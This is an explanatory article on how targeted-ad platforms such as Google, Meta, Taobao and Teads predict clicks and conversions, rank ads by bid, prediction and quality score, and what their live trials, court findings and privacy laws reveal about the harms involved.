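# Behavioural prediction and ad-quality scoring in targeted advertising: what is optimised and what harms follow

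## How an online ad is chosen for one person

Targeted advertising uses data about a person, and about what they are doing at the moment, to choose which ad to show them. It pays for many free online services, such as web search, social networks and video sites. Every reader of a newspaper page sees the same ad, but an online platform uses software to sell each ad space separately for each person, at the moment the space appears. The industry calls one showing of one ad to one person an *impression*, so three showings to the same person count as three impressions.

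Which ad wins the space depends on the advertiser's bid, a prediction of how likely this person is to respond, and a score for the ad's quality. Platforms produce the prediction and the score with machine-learning models, software that makes estimates from records of past behaviour.

### From an empty slot to a logged response

An ad slot opens when someone types a search or scrolls through an app. A *search ad* appears beside search results, and the query shows fairly directly what the person wants. A *feed ad* appears between the posts, photos and videos of a service such as Facebook or Instagram. The person hasn't asked for anything in particular there, so the platform has to infer their interests from what they have looked at, liked or bought before. Feed ads therefore depend more on prediction, but both kinds are chosen in much the same stages.

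The platform first finds the ads that are eligible to be shown. Eligibility depends partly on *targeting*, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. On a search engine, advertisers mainly target keywords and places; on a social network, they may target a location, an age range, a set of interests or a list of existing customers. Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers, gives the example of a user who searches for "pizza delivery". Google collects the ads whose keywords match the phrase closely enough, then drops any that target a different country or that it has disapproved.

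A feed has no keyword to narrow the choice of ads, and a very large number might suit any one person. *Retrieval* is a fast, rough selection that reduces this number. Meta (2024), the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, describes it as the first stage of its ad system, which cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand and passes them to larger and more sophisticated models. All this has to happen while the person waits for the screen to fill. Meta (2026) reports that a similar cut for photos and short videos rather than ads, from millions of items to thousands, takes under 100 milliseconds. An ad that is dropped at retrieval never reaches the auction, however much its advertiser would have paid.

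For each remaining ad, a model estimates the probability that this person will respond if the platform shows it to them. The response may be a click or a *conversion*, which is the action an advertiser wants after the impression, such as a purchase or a sign-up. This estimate is the *predicted action rate*. The *click-through rate* is the share of impressions that people click, so 20 clicks on 1,000 impressions make a rate of 2%. Google calls the click version of the predicted action rate pCTR, and Meta's term is estimated action rate.

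The platform then combines the bid, the predicted action rate and the *ad-quality score*, its estimate of how good or bad the ad is for the people who see it. It ranks competing ads by the resulting number, the *auction score*. Google calls its version Ad Rank and sets a minimum for it, so a results page can appear with no ads. On a results page, the highest-ranked ads fill the available positions in order. In a feed, ads typically compete for one slot at a time.

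Once the ad is on the screen, the platform logs whether the person scrolls past it, clicks it, hides it, or buys the product, perhaps two days later. These records become training data for the next version of the model, but they cover only ads that people saw. Jose might have clicked on an ad that lost the auction, but the platform can't learn that from its logs. If the model underrates an ad, the ad will lose auctions, so the platform will collect little of the data that would correct the estimate.

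An advertiser's targeting determines who is eligible to see an ad. The platform then chooses which of those people see it, a step called *delivery*. If an employer targets all one million adults in a city with a budget that buys 10,000 impressions, at most 1% of them will see the ad. The platform chooses those people largely by predicted action rate. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that delivery can favour one demographic group even when the advertiser's targeting favours none.

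### An auction between two ads

Take one slot and two ads, and leave quality scores aside for now. Both advertisers pay only when someone clicks.

| | Bid per click | Predicted action rate | Auction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | $4.00 | 1% | 4.00 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
| Ad B | $1.50 | 4% | 1.50 × 0.04 = 0.06 |

The score is the amount of money the platform could expect to collect from one impression if the advertiser paid its full bid. Ad A is worth up to 4 cents per impression and Ad B up to 6 cents, so Ad B wins, although its advertiser offered much less for a click.

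In a *second-price auction*, the winner pays the lowest price that would have matched the runner-up's score, rather than its full bid. The price per click is therefore the runner-up's score divided by the winner's predicted action rate. Ad B has a predicted action rate of 4% and needs a score of 0.04 to match Ad A, so it pays 0.04 / 0.04 = $1.00 per click.

This rule is meant to give advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. Suppose a click is worth $1.50 to the advertiser behind Ad B. Cutting the bid to $1.10 would save nothing, since the price would still be $1.00, and cutting it below $1.00 would lose clicks that were worth buying. Ad A's advertiser, to whom a click is worth $4.00, could win by bidding above $6.00, but it would then pay 0.06 / 0.01 = $6.00 per click and lose $2.00 each time. This reasoning assumes a single slot. When several positions are sold at once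 and each winner pays just enough to stay above the next, an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding less than a click is worth.

If the platform ranked by bid alone, Ad A would win the slot and pay Ad B's bid of $1.50 per click. At one click per hundred impressions, the platform would earn $15 per thousand impressions. When it ranks by bid times predicted action rate, Ad B wins and pays $1.00 for each of 40 clicks, so the platform earns $40 per thousand impressions. Using the prediction more than doubles the platform's income from the same two advertisers, and the person sees an ad they are four times as likely to click.

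The prediction counts as much as the bid because the score is their product. If the model's estimate for Ad B fell from 4% to 2.5%, Ad B's score would fall to 0.0375 and Ad A would win at $3.75 per click, even though neither advertiser had changed anything. If the estimate for Ad B rose to 8% instead, Ad B would still win and its price would halve to $0.50. Google tells advertisers on its help page that a lower bidder can take a higher position at a lower price if its ads and landing pages are good enough.

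These figures assume the estimates are right. Suppose the model predicts a 4% click rate for Ad B, but people like this one click it only 1% of the time. The platform then collects $1.00 on each of ten clicks per thousand impressions, or $10. With a correct estimate, Ad B would have scored 0.015 and Ad A would have won the slot at $1.50 per click, earning the platform $15. The platform loses a third of the income it could have earned from the slot, and Ad A's advertiser loses an auction it should have won and cannot find out.

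Real auctions add further terms. Imana and colleagues give Meta's formula for what it calls total value:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

With this formula, Ad A would win in the example if its quality score were more than 0.02 higher. Google's Ad Rank also depends on the context of the search, the competitiveness of the auction and the expected effect of extra elements in the ad.

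The platform often sets the bid as well. Imana and colleagues explain that on Meta, advertisers generally state a budget and the platform bids for each user on their behalf. Ad A's $4.00 bid could have been set this way. If a sale is worth $100 to the advertiser, and a model predicts that 4% of the people who click will buy, then a click is worth $4.00. Both the action rate and the bid in the ad's score would then depend on predictions.

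### Users, advertisers and platforms

Users come to the platform for something other than ads, such as a phone number, a friend's photographs or a pizza. They may welcome a relevant ad, and a misleading one can harm them, but they place no bid. Their interests affect which ad is chosen only to the extent that the predicted action rate and the quality score reflect those interests, and a click is a rough guide to whether someone was glad to see an ad.

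Advertisers want *caused conversions*, which are conversions that would not have happened without the ad. Platforms can easily count a looser category, conversions that followed an ad and that the platform credits to it. Google's example ends with Jose ordering a pizza, which the pizzeria would record as a conversion. But Jose was looking for pizza delivery before any ad appeared, and he might have ordered from the same place through an ordinary search result. A model trained on credited conversions will tend to direct ads to people who were about to buy anyway.

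The platform earns more today by filling more ad slots at higher prices, but its future revenue depends on users coming back and advertisers renewing their budgets. It therefore has a reason to hold back ads that annoy or cheat people, and the quality score is one way to do so. A platform with a feed also has a reason to raise *engagement*, the measured activity of users such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent, because longer visits open more slots. The platform's position among the three parties is unusual because it runs the auction, makes the predictions that decide it, often sets the bids, and then reports to the advertiser how well the ad did.

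### The scale of the business

Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $294.7 billion of its $402.8 billion revenue from advertising in 2025. Of that ad revenue, $224.5 billion came from Google Search and other Google properties such as Gmail, Maps and the Play app store, $40.4 billion came from YouTube, and $29.8 billion came from ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps. Meta earned almost all of its 2025 revenue from ads, $196.2 billion out of $201.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Its ad revenue was about $55 for each of the 3.58 billion people who used one of its services on an average day that December. The daily figure was 3.60 billion by June 2026 (Meta, 2026).

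Revenue from Google Search and the other properties continued to grow in the third quarter of 2026, rising 12% on the year to $63.35 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Meta's advertising revenue rose 26% to $63.06 billion in the same quarter (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026), out of total revenue of $64.6 billion (Meta, 2026). Amazon, which sells ads alongside the products in its shop, had smaller advertising sales of $19.64 billion, up 11% (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026).

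Ad revenue is quantity times price, and Meta's growth came more from price than Google's did. Meta showed 10% more ads at a 14% higher average price. On Google's own properties, ad clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%, according to the company's quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Better prediction could explain part of Meta's price rise, because an impression is worth more to an advertiser when the person seeing it is likelier to buy. Meta credits its AI systems with helping, but EconoTimes notes that the company did not specify how much of the increase came from them. Stronger demand from advertisers would also raise prices.

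### Why outsiders see so little

These filings give totals and percentage changes. Alphabet, for example, reports the percentage growth in paid clicks but not the number of clicks. The numbers that decide a single auction are even harder to obtain. Imana and colleagues write that an advertiser on Meta cannot see the bid placed on its behalf, the estimated action rate, the quality score or the cost of reaching any one user. Users know only which ad they saw, and two people side by side may see different ads. Platforms have commercial reasons for keeping this information secret, since rivals could copy a published scoring rule and dishonest advertisers could exploit it.

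Even official oversight can be limited. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discrimination in housing ads by agreeing to an outside reviewer, among other terms. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, subject to the department's consent. Every four months the reviewer takes aggregate figures that Meta has prepared and checks the arithmetic against the agreed targets. It has no privileged access to internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs.

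Public knowledge of how ads are chosen therefore comes from several kinds of evidence, all incomplete. Engineering papers by the platforms' own staff describe real systems in detail and often report live trials, but the companies choose what to publish and usually judge success by their own measures, such as clicks or revenue. Courts can compel documents and testimony that no company would volunteer, but only on the points in dispute, and the facts may be years old by the time of a judgment. Theorists build mathematical models of a platform and prove what follows from stated assumptions. A proof can show that accurate prediction may still leave people worse off, but not how often that happens on any real platform.

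Outside researchers can also run a *paired-ad test*, in which they buy two ads with the same target audience, budget and timing and compare who is shown each. Because the targeting is identical, a difference between the two groups points to delivery, but researchers can't tell from the test which part of the system produced it. In a randomised experiment, researchers change what some randomly chosen people see and measure what they go on to buy, believe or feel. This provides the most direct evidence of cause and effect, at least for the participants and the period studied.

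Internal company records made public through leaks and lawsuits can show what a platform's staff measured and what they did about it, but whoever released the records chose which ones to release. Some researchers recruit volunteers who share the ads that appear on their screens. This can capture ads that no public archive holds, but the volunteers may not resemble other users, and they see only the ads that won the auction.

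## How platforms predict clicks and purchases: engineering papers and live trials

Engineers at Google, Meta, Alibaba and several smaller advertising companies have published descriptions of the models that produce predicted action rates.

### Inputs, outputs and training

For every ad that survives retrieval, the model takes in a description of the person, the ad and the moment, and returns a probability for each action of interest. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, sort the inputs to Meta's ad-ranking model into four groups:

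- the user: demographics, summary statistics and a list of past actions
- the ad: its content, its landing page and facts about the advertiser
- earlier interactions between this user and this ad
- the context: the time, the device and the part of the app

The outputs include the chance of a click and the chance of a conversion.

*On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that predicts clicks on Google's search ads. The model's most important input is the wording of the query and of the ad's headline. It must also account for the ad's position on the page and its appearance, since both affect how many people click.

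Each logged impression becomes one training example, with a label of 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. Training compares the model's prediction p with the label and assigns a penalty, called *cross-entropy* or *log loss*:

Loss = −ln(p) after a click, and −ln(1 − p) after no click

If the model predicts a 4% chance of a click and the person doesn't click, the loss is 0.04. If the person does click, the loss is 3.22. If the model predicts 0.1% and the person clicks, the loss is 6.91, so the penalty grows quickly for confident mistakes.

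After each example or batch of examples, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to reduce the loss. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) explains that in the simpler model Google used in 2013, the adjustment is proportional to the prediction minus the label. If the model predicts 4% for 100 similar impressions, each click pushes the prediction up by 0.96 units and each non-click pushes it down by 0.04. With four clicks and 96 non-clicks, the pushes total 3.84 units in each direction, so the prediction doesn't change. With five clicks, it rises. Log loss therefore moves predictions towards the true rate.

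Most impressions get no click, and storing and processing them all takes a lot of storage and computing power. Google's engineers discard a random share of the non-clicks and give the rest extra weight. If they kept one in ten, each would count ten times, which would keep the predicted click rates correct on average. They also discard some of the ads that were so far down the page that the person probably never saw them.

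A non-click is an ambiguous label for the same reason. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) built a click model for a real-time bidding system, software that bids for individual ad slots as they come up for sale. Because a person who doesn't click may not have noticed the ad, they set the training target for a non-click slightly above zero, and the model's predictions improved.

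Models also get worse as people's behaviour changes. Google's model keeps learning from new examples in the order they happened. Its engineers test the model on each example before training it on that example, which shows how well it predicts events it hasn't seen. When Ploshkin and colleagues stopped updating their model's weights, its advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, even though it still received each user's latest actions. They now retrain it daily.

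### Why an auction needs calibrated predictions

A model has good *calibration* if its predicted rates match the observed ones. For example, of the impressions it gives a 2% chance of a click, about 2% are clicked. *Deep Character-Level Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search* (2017) measures calibration as expected clicks divided by observed clicks, so a value of 1.2 means the model predicted 20% more clicks than occurred. The paper calls good calibration critical for ad auctions because it ensures advertisers pay a fair price.

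In the simple two-ad auction above, a model that doubled both predictions would not change the winner or the price. If it predicted 2% instead of 1% for Ad A and 8% instead of 4% for Ad B, Ad B would still win. Its price would still be $1.00 per click because the runner-up's score and the winner's predicted rate would both have doubled.

An error that scales every prediction equally no longer cancels out when the auction includes a term that isn't multiplied by the prediction. Meta adds a quality score to the product of bid and prediction, so doubling every prediction would halve the influence of quality. Inflated predictions could also lift a poor ad over Google's minimum score. Anil and colleagues point out that the system has to estimate what each ad is worth compared with an empty space. When the platform sets the bids itself, doubling the model's estimate of how many clicks lead to a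 sale will also double the bid for each click.

Prediction errors that differ between ads matter even in the simplest auction, and a good overall average can hide them. Suppose a model predicts a 2% click rate for two ads shown equally often, but the actual rates are 1% and 3%. Total predicted clicks equal total observed clicks, so the calibration ratio is 1.0, but the first ad gets twice the auction score it should and the second gets two-thirds of the score it should.

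Anil and colleagues write that training on log loss tends to remove the average error in predicted click rates but not the errors in individual predictions, so they want every prediction to be well calibrated relative to the others. In their example, two sites compete on the query "yarn for sale" with predicted click rates of 15.3% and 10.4%. If each site's score is its bid multiplied by its predicted click rate, the second site has to bid 47% more than the first to win. An error in either prediction changes that percentage.

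Engineers can also correct a model's predictions after it has made them. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012) studies such corrections. If the model predicted a 5% click rate for a set of past impressions and people clicked on only 4% of them, the correction changes predictions of 5% to 4%. One common method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth S-shaped curve to past results, and another, isotonic regression, fits a series of rising steps. According to the paper, search-ad auctions maximise the combined value to the search engine and the advertiser only if bids reflect what a click is worth and the true click rates are known. Real auctions have only estimates of those rates, so their efficiency depends on the quality of the predictions.

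### Normalised entropy

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every impression the overall click rate would be calibrated, but it couldn't tell a promising ad from a hopeless one. Log loss captures both qualities, but its size depends on how common clicks are, which makes raw values hard to interpret. *Normalised entropy* (NE) divides the model's average log loss by the loss from always guessing the overall rate r:

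NE = average log loss / −[r ln(r) + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

At a click rate of 1%, the denominator is −[0.01 × ln(0.01) + 0.99 × ln(0.99)] = 0.0461 + 0.0099 = 0.0560. A model with an average loss of 0.0448 has an NE of 0.0448 / 0.0560 = 0.80, so its loss is a fifth lower than the loss from always predicting the average click rate. An NE of 1 means the model does no better than that constant guess, and a model that correctly predicted every outcome with certainty would score 0.

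Real scores are far from 0. Ploshkin and colleagues report an NE of 0.7204 for their previous model and 0.7146 for its replacement. Even the better model leaves 71% of the baseline loss, because whether someone clicks on a given ad at a given moment is largely unpredictable from the data. The predictions are still valuable, since an auction only needs an estimate of which ad is more likely to get a click, and by how much.

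The improvements in NE that companies pursue look tiny. Xiong and colleagues treat a 0.02% reduction as statistically significant on Meta's data and large enough to affect revenue measurably. Such a reduction would take a model's NE from 0.80 to 0.79984.

### From logistic regression to embeddings

Google's 2013 system used *logistic regression*. Each feature, such as a word in the query or an identifier for the ad, has its own weight. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the sum into a probability. McMahan and colleagues describe models with billions of weights, though a single impression might use only hundreds. In some of these models, half of the distinct features occurred just once in billions of training examples, so much of the engineering went into keeping these rare features from taking up memory.

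A model that only adds up the effects of separate features can't capture two features that matter only in combination, unless an engineer adds the combination by hand. Facebook's engineers used decision trees to capture such combinations. A decision tree sorts impressions through a series of yes-or-no questions, so each endpoint represents a combination of answers. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that decision trees combined with logistic regression performed over 3% better than either method alone. Facebook then had over 750 million daily users and more than a million active advertisers.

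Later models replaced the single weight per feature with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model learns for each word, ad or other item. Items that predict similar behaviour tend to end up with similar lists, so what the model learns about one item can improve its predictions for another. A neural network then combines the embeddings. Google's version in 2022 had billions of weights, was trained on more than 100 billion examples and handled well over 100,000 requests a second.

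Anil and colleagues write that many techniques from the research literature made the model significantly more accurate but weren't worth the computing power. For example, they didn't use *attention*, the mechanism behind large language models that lets a network weigh each part of its input against the others. Queries and headlines are short, and simple fragments of words gave a better balance between accuracy and computing power.

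### LLaTTE: a long history in two stages

Attention makes more sense when the input is a long record of behaviour. Older models typically summarised a person's past in hand-designed features, whereas Meta's newer models receive the sequence of actions itself. Each entry records the action's time, type, item and location within Meta's apps, often with an embedding of the item's content. Someone who looked at tents, then sleeping bags, then flights may be planning a trip, which might not be apparent from a count of clicks by category.

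Longer histories of users' actions improve predictions but take longer to process. Meta's ranking model must score hundreds of ads within milliseconds, trillions of times a day, which limits it to about 400 past actions of each type and a few layers of computation. LLaTTE, the system that Xiong and colleagues describe, gets around this limit by dividing the work.

1. When a user does something especially informative, usually a conversion, a large offline model processes their long history and compresses it into 2,048 numbers, which it stores.
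2. When the user next opens the app, a small online model looks up those numbers, combines them with the user's recent actions and the details of each candidate ad, and predicts the action rates.

The offline model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the online one. It handles thousands of actions in production and up to 5,000 in the experiments. The user doesn't wait for this computation, and Meta measured no change in response times, even for the slowest 1% of requests.

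The drawback is that the offline model runs before the competing ads are known. Its summary of the person has to be general, so it may lose details that matter for only one kind of ad. The summary also goes out of date. In one experiment, a larger offline model cut its own NE by 0.14% and the online model's by 0.07%, so half the gain carried over. Xiong and colleagues consider this a good result, since 25–30% is more typical.

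Each configuration in the main experiments was trained on 30 billion examples. Lengthening the history improved accuracy more per unit of computation than adding layers or widening them. The best 1,000-action history contained 500 ad views and 500 conversions. Using only views raised prediction error (NE) by 0.15%, because a view is weak evidence of what someone wants. The error rose by 0.105% with only conversions, because purchases are rare and a thousand of them go back to a time when the person may have wanted other things.

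The model also did better when it had information about the items' content, some of it from versions of Llama, Meta's language model, adapted for the purpose. Going from one layer to four cut NE by about 0.07% when the model used only item identifiers, and by about 0.12% when it also used embeddings of the items' content.

In live use, the two stages together lowered NE by about 0.25% and raised conversions on Facebook's feed and its short videos, Reels, by 4.3%. Xiong and colleagues put the benefit to Meta at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The gain in conversions was probably much larger than the drop in error because NE averages over every impression, including the great majority where the user was never going to respond, while the auction picks the top few ads from hundreds of close competitors, so small corrections can change which ad wins.

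In its own account of the same technology, Meta reports 6% more conversions on Instagram, and 3% more conversions and 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook. These are cumulative totals that include gains from other improvements to its models, so they neither contradict nor confirm the 4.3%.

### GEM and the Adaptive Ranking Model

LLaTTE is part of a larger system, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM. GEM mainly predicts how people respond to ads rather than writing them, despite its name. It has trillions of weights in its embedding tables and billions elsewhere, and it trains on several thousand of the latest graphics processors. In twelve months, Meta quadrupled the computation used to train it.

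A model of this size takes too much computation to run on every ad, so Meta uses it mainly to help train hundreds of smaller models, each for a particular app or objective. In one method, *distillation*, a small model learns from GEM's predictions as well as from what users did. Suppose GEM gives an impression a 3% chance of a click and the person doesn't click. The log contains only a 0, but the small model can learn from GEM's 3% that the impression was fairly promising. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time the small model is trained on them, so an extra component adjusts them to recent outcomes. Some of the small models also reuse GEM's embeddings or parts of its network directly.

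Meta reports that its methods transfer knowledge twice as effectively as standard distillation. It credits GEM with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. The arrangement also lets Meta apply what it learns in one place to others, such as using activity around video ads on Instagram to improve predictions for Facebook's feed. A systematic error in GEM could presumably spread the same way.

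The Adaptive Ranking Model, which Meta launched on Instagram in late 2025, uses a very large model to rank ads as each request arrives. It can have around a trillion parameters (weights and embedding numbers) and still respond in roughly a tenth of a second. Two techniques limit the computation this requires. The system matches the size of the model to the request, using the heaviest computation only where it is worthwhile. It also processes the user's history once per request and shares the result among all the candidate ads. The older approach handled each pair of user and ad separately, so with 500 candidates it would have repeated much of the same work 500 times.

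Meta says the model raised conversions by 3% and click-through rate by 5% "for targeted users". It doesn't explain who these users are, so the figures may not apply to Instagram as a whole. Adding them to the gains from GEM and LLaTTE would also be a mistake, because the systems overlap and each figure compares a new version with whatever Meta was running before.

### Taobao and the open web

Engineers at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao handled long histories differently. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EST*, keep a person's 300 most recent actions and search up to 5,000 older ones for the 50 most relevant to the ad under consideration. For a running-shoe ad, the search retrieves last year's activity involving running shoes, which LLaTTE's offline summary might have dropped. The drawback is that part of the computation depends on the ad, so the system has to repeat that part for every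 candidate.

To save computation elsewhere, Liu and colleagues tested which of the model's comparisons are necessary. They blocked one kind at a time and measured how often the model still ranked a clicked impression above an unclicked one. Blocking comparisons of past actions with the ad and the user's profile lowered this measure by 0.20%, while blocking comparisons among the past actions themselves lowered it by only 0.01%. A design that kept just the important comparisons used 72% less computation than one that compared everything, with almost no loss of accuracy. This test measures only the order of the predictions. Doubling all of them would leave the result unchanged, so a good score doesn't guarantee calibration.

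The real-time bidding system of Ploshkin and colleagues is closer to LLaTTE. Their system compresses up to 8,192 events from the past year into a small set of summaries and refreshes them every day. The engineers also trained a larger model on the uncompressed histories. It required too much computation to use for live ads, so they used it to train the smaller model, which kept 72% of the larger model's advantage over the previous system.

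Unlike these companies, Teads, which places ads on publishers' websites, often can't recognise a returning user. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (Vernier, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has browsing histories only for people who opted in, keeps at most 16 events per person and deletes them after seven days. A better model of even these short histories produced a measurable gain.

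### What the live trials measure

A live trial, or A/B test, is a randomised experiment in which some users get a new model and others keep the old one.

| Trial | Past actions available per person | Result with the new model | Length and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues (Meta) | thousands | conversions +4.3% | not given in the main text |
| Liu and colleagues (Taobao) | up to 5,000, plus 300 recent | click-through rate +1.22%, revenue per thousand impressions +3.27% | not given |
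| Ploshkin and colleagues | up to 8,192 | value of conversions +4.65%, clicks +2.96% | 7 days; p < 0.001 |
| Vernier and colleagues (Teads) | up to 16 | click-through rate +2.13% | 7 days; 80% interval from +1.55% to +3.17% |

Four companies with different data all found that a better model of past behaviour brought more clicks or conversions, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke. The best documented result comes from Ploshkin and colleagues. Chance alone would produce differences as large as theirs less than once in a thousand trials, and a second test a month after the launch confirmed them. The Teads interval is less demanding than the usual 95% one, since about one in five intervals of this kind will miss the true value.

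The sizes of the gains are harder to compare because each company measured its new model against its own previous one, and a weaker previous model produces a larger gain. The published gains are also a selected sample, since companies are unlikely to publish papers about models that failed their trials.

Randomly assigning users to the old or new model doesn't fully separate the two groups, because they share the same advertisers. If the new model spends an advertiser's budget faster, less remains for users who still have the old one. The old model then looks worse than it is, and some of the measured gain will vanish once everyone has the new model. Teads dealt with this by dividing each campaign's budget equally between the groups. Ploshkin and colleagues' main measure, the value of conversions at the same advertising budget, serves a similar purpose.

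These trials also show little about who benefits. On Taobao, revenue per thousand impressions rose by more than the click-through rate, so revenue per click rose by about 2%. Advertisers may have paid more for the same kind of click, or the model may have found clicks that were worth more to them. Meta counts conversions that followed an ad, whether or not the ad caused them. At Teads, by contrast, advertisers paid 1.13% less per click.

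None of the four gives a measure of user welfare. An extra purchase counts as a success whether the buyer liked the product, returned it or could have bought it for less elsewhere. The trial results don't show whether people saw more misleading ads or spent more than they intended, or whether the gains were similar for men and women or for rich and poor. A platform could measure some of this by surveying users and tracking returns for longer than a week. Without such data, a rise in conversions is evidence that the model predicts and selects better, but only weak evidence that users are better off.

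### Personal data and legal limits

GEM trains on what people do with ordinary posts as well as with ads, and Meta plans eventually to rank both with a single model. GEM's inputs include age, location and long records of clicks and views from Meta's apps. Conversion data also covers activity outside those apps, because many purchases happen on advertisers' own websites, which report them to Meta.

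Conversations with AI assistants are a newer source of data for personalising ads. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's exchanges with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and ads from 16 December. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and certain other sensitive subjects to show people ads. At launch, the change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

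EU law sets the firmest limits. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, even if the user consents. It also bans ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Platforms don't have to collect extra data to check users' ages, so a teenager who gives a false age may still see these ads.

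The ban on sensitive data is hard to apply to models that learn from raw behaviour. A model can pick up a person's religion from visits to a church's page, even without a field marked "religion", and it is hard to tell what information remains in a summary of 2,048 numbers. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a record of visits to websites or apps that relate to a sensitive category can itself count as sensitive data.

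The length of the histories raises a separate legal question. In October 2024, the same court ruled on a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had brought against Meta. It held that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. The court didn't set a maximum period. In December 2025, Meta agreed under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, to let users in the EU choose to share less data and see less personalised ads, starting in January 2026.

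The Teads model still makes predictions for users who have opted out, using only the current page and ad. Vernier and colleagues measured its improvement over the previous model by *relative information gain*, which is 1 minus NE. This score rose by 0.99% for impressions with no browsing history, most of which came from people who had opted out, and by 1.62% for impressions with some history.

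## What ad-quality scores and auctions reward: platform documents and court findings

Google and Meta both use their predictions in a formula that ranks competing ads. An antitrust trial made Google's formula public, and Meta publishes an outline of its own. Both companies tell advertisers that they rank ads on quality as well as money, but much of what they call quality is a prediction of what people will click.

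### Google's formula

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in internet search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which decided the case against Google, sets out the score that ranks text ads, the written ads beside search results. Google's internal name for the score is LTV:

LTV = bid × pCTR − β

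As in the two-ad auction, the bid multiplied by pCTR is the most the platform could expect to collect from one impression. The court found that pCTR also stands in for the ad's quality, presumably because people tend to click on ads that look useful to them. The last term, β (beta), approximates how showing the ad will affect people's future engagement with ads. An ad that puts people off clicking has a positive β, which lowers its score.

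The formula subtracts β from an amount of money, so β must be an amount of money too. Suppose someone will see 1,000 more ads over the coming months, each worth 2 cents to Google, or $20 in all. If one disappointing ad makes that person 0.05% less likely to click on the rest, it costs Google 1 cent, so its β is $0.01.

If Ad B in the earlier auction has that β and Ad A has none, Ad B's score falls from 0.06 to 0.05, which still beats Ad A's 0.04. But Ad B's price per click rises from $1.00 to (0.04 + 0.01) / 0.04 = $1.25, because it must now cover the penalty as well as match Ad A's score. With a β of 0.025, Ad B would score 0.035 and lose the slot to Ad A.

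A rich enough advertiser can offset a penalty of this kind by bidding more. A β of 0.01 lowers Ad B's score by a sixth. If a law firm bids $50 per click and has a 4% click rate, its ad scores 2.00 before the penalty, and the same β lowers that score by only 0.5%.

Google also sets a minimum score, which works as a price floor. If the minimum were 0.02 and Ad A dropped out, Ad B would face no competitor but would still pay 0.02 / 0.04 = $0.50 per click. Raising the minimum to 0.03 would raise that price to $0.75. Google tells advertisers that the minimum tests whether an ad has a high enough expected click-through rate and will give people a good experience. The minimum can serve that purpose and also raise revenue, and an advertiser who sees only the final price can't tell which purpose a change served.

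### How people learn to ignore ads

Google had a commercial reason to penalise bad ads, because people who keep seeing them tend to stop looking at ads or clicking on them. *Focusing on the Long-Term* (2015), by the Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes experiments that measured this effect, called *ads blindness*. Good ads have the opposite effect, called *ads sightedness*.

An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this kind of learning. If Google shows one group of users more ads than another, the groups' clicks will differ partly because the pages differ and partly because the users are changing. The simplest way to separate the two effects is to show one group the altered ads for some weeks while a comparison group sees the usual ones, and then show both groups identical pages. If the first group still clicks less, the difference must come from what those users learned. But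 this method measures the learning only after the altered ads stop, which is also when users start to unlearn the habit.

The researchers therefore also used a design that measures users' learning every day. It relies on cookies, small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. One set of cookies gets the altered ads every day, while a second set, newly sampled each day, gets them for that day only. Both sets see the same kind of ads on the same day, so a gap between their click rates reflects the first set's longer exposure. The design tends to understate the learning, because someone who deletes their cookies looks like a new user but still remembers the ads.

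Ad blindness depended on the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of its landing page. The team used these results to build a model that predicts the long-term change in clicking from measures available during a short test. Google used the findings to give ad quality more weight in its search-ad auction and to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by 50%.

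Hohnhold and colleagues conclude that showing fewer ads can leave long-term revenue unchanged or even raise it. When a platform halves the number of ads, it removes the weakest ones. If those ads had brought in 10% of clicks, the platform would recover the loss once people became 11% more likely to click on each remaining ad.

The experiments are good evidence that people learn, since the groups were random and differed only in the ads they had seen before. They are much weaker evidence on whether the auction protects people. Google measured willingness to click on ads, which matters to Google whether or not the clicks benefit the user. If someone buys a useless supplement and never finds out that it doesn't work, they will keep clicking as before, and a β based on future clicks will not reflect the harm. A dull but honest pension ad might even get a worse β than the supplement ad.

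### Meta's formula

Meta adds a quality score to the product of bid and estimated action rate, where Google subtracts β. A quality score of −0.01 would have the same effect as a β of 0.01, so the two formulas have the same shape. The companies differ more in the evidence behind the extra term. Meta's help pages for advertisers describe ad quality as an estimate from many sources, and they name these signals:

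- feedback from people who see the ad, including how often they hide it
- withheld information, as in a headline that leaves out the key fact so that people have to click to learn it
- sensationalised language, which exaggerates what the landing page will deliver
- engagement bait, which asks people to like, share or comment for the sake of the numbers

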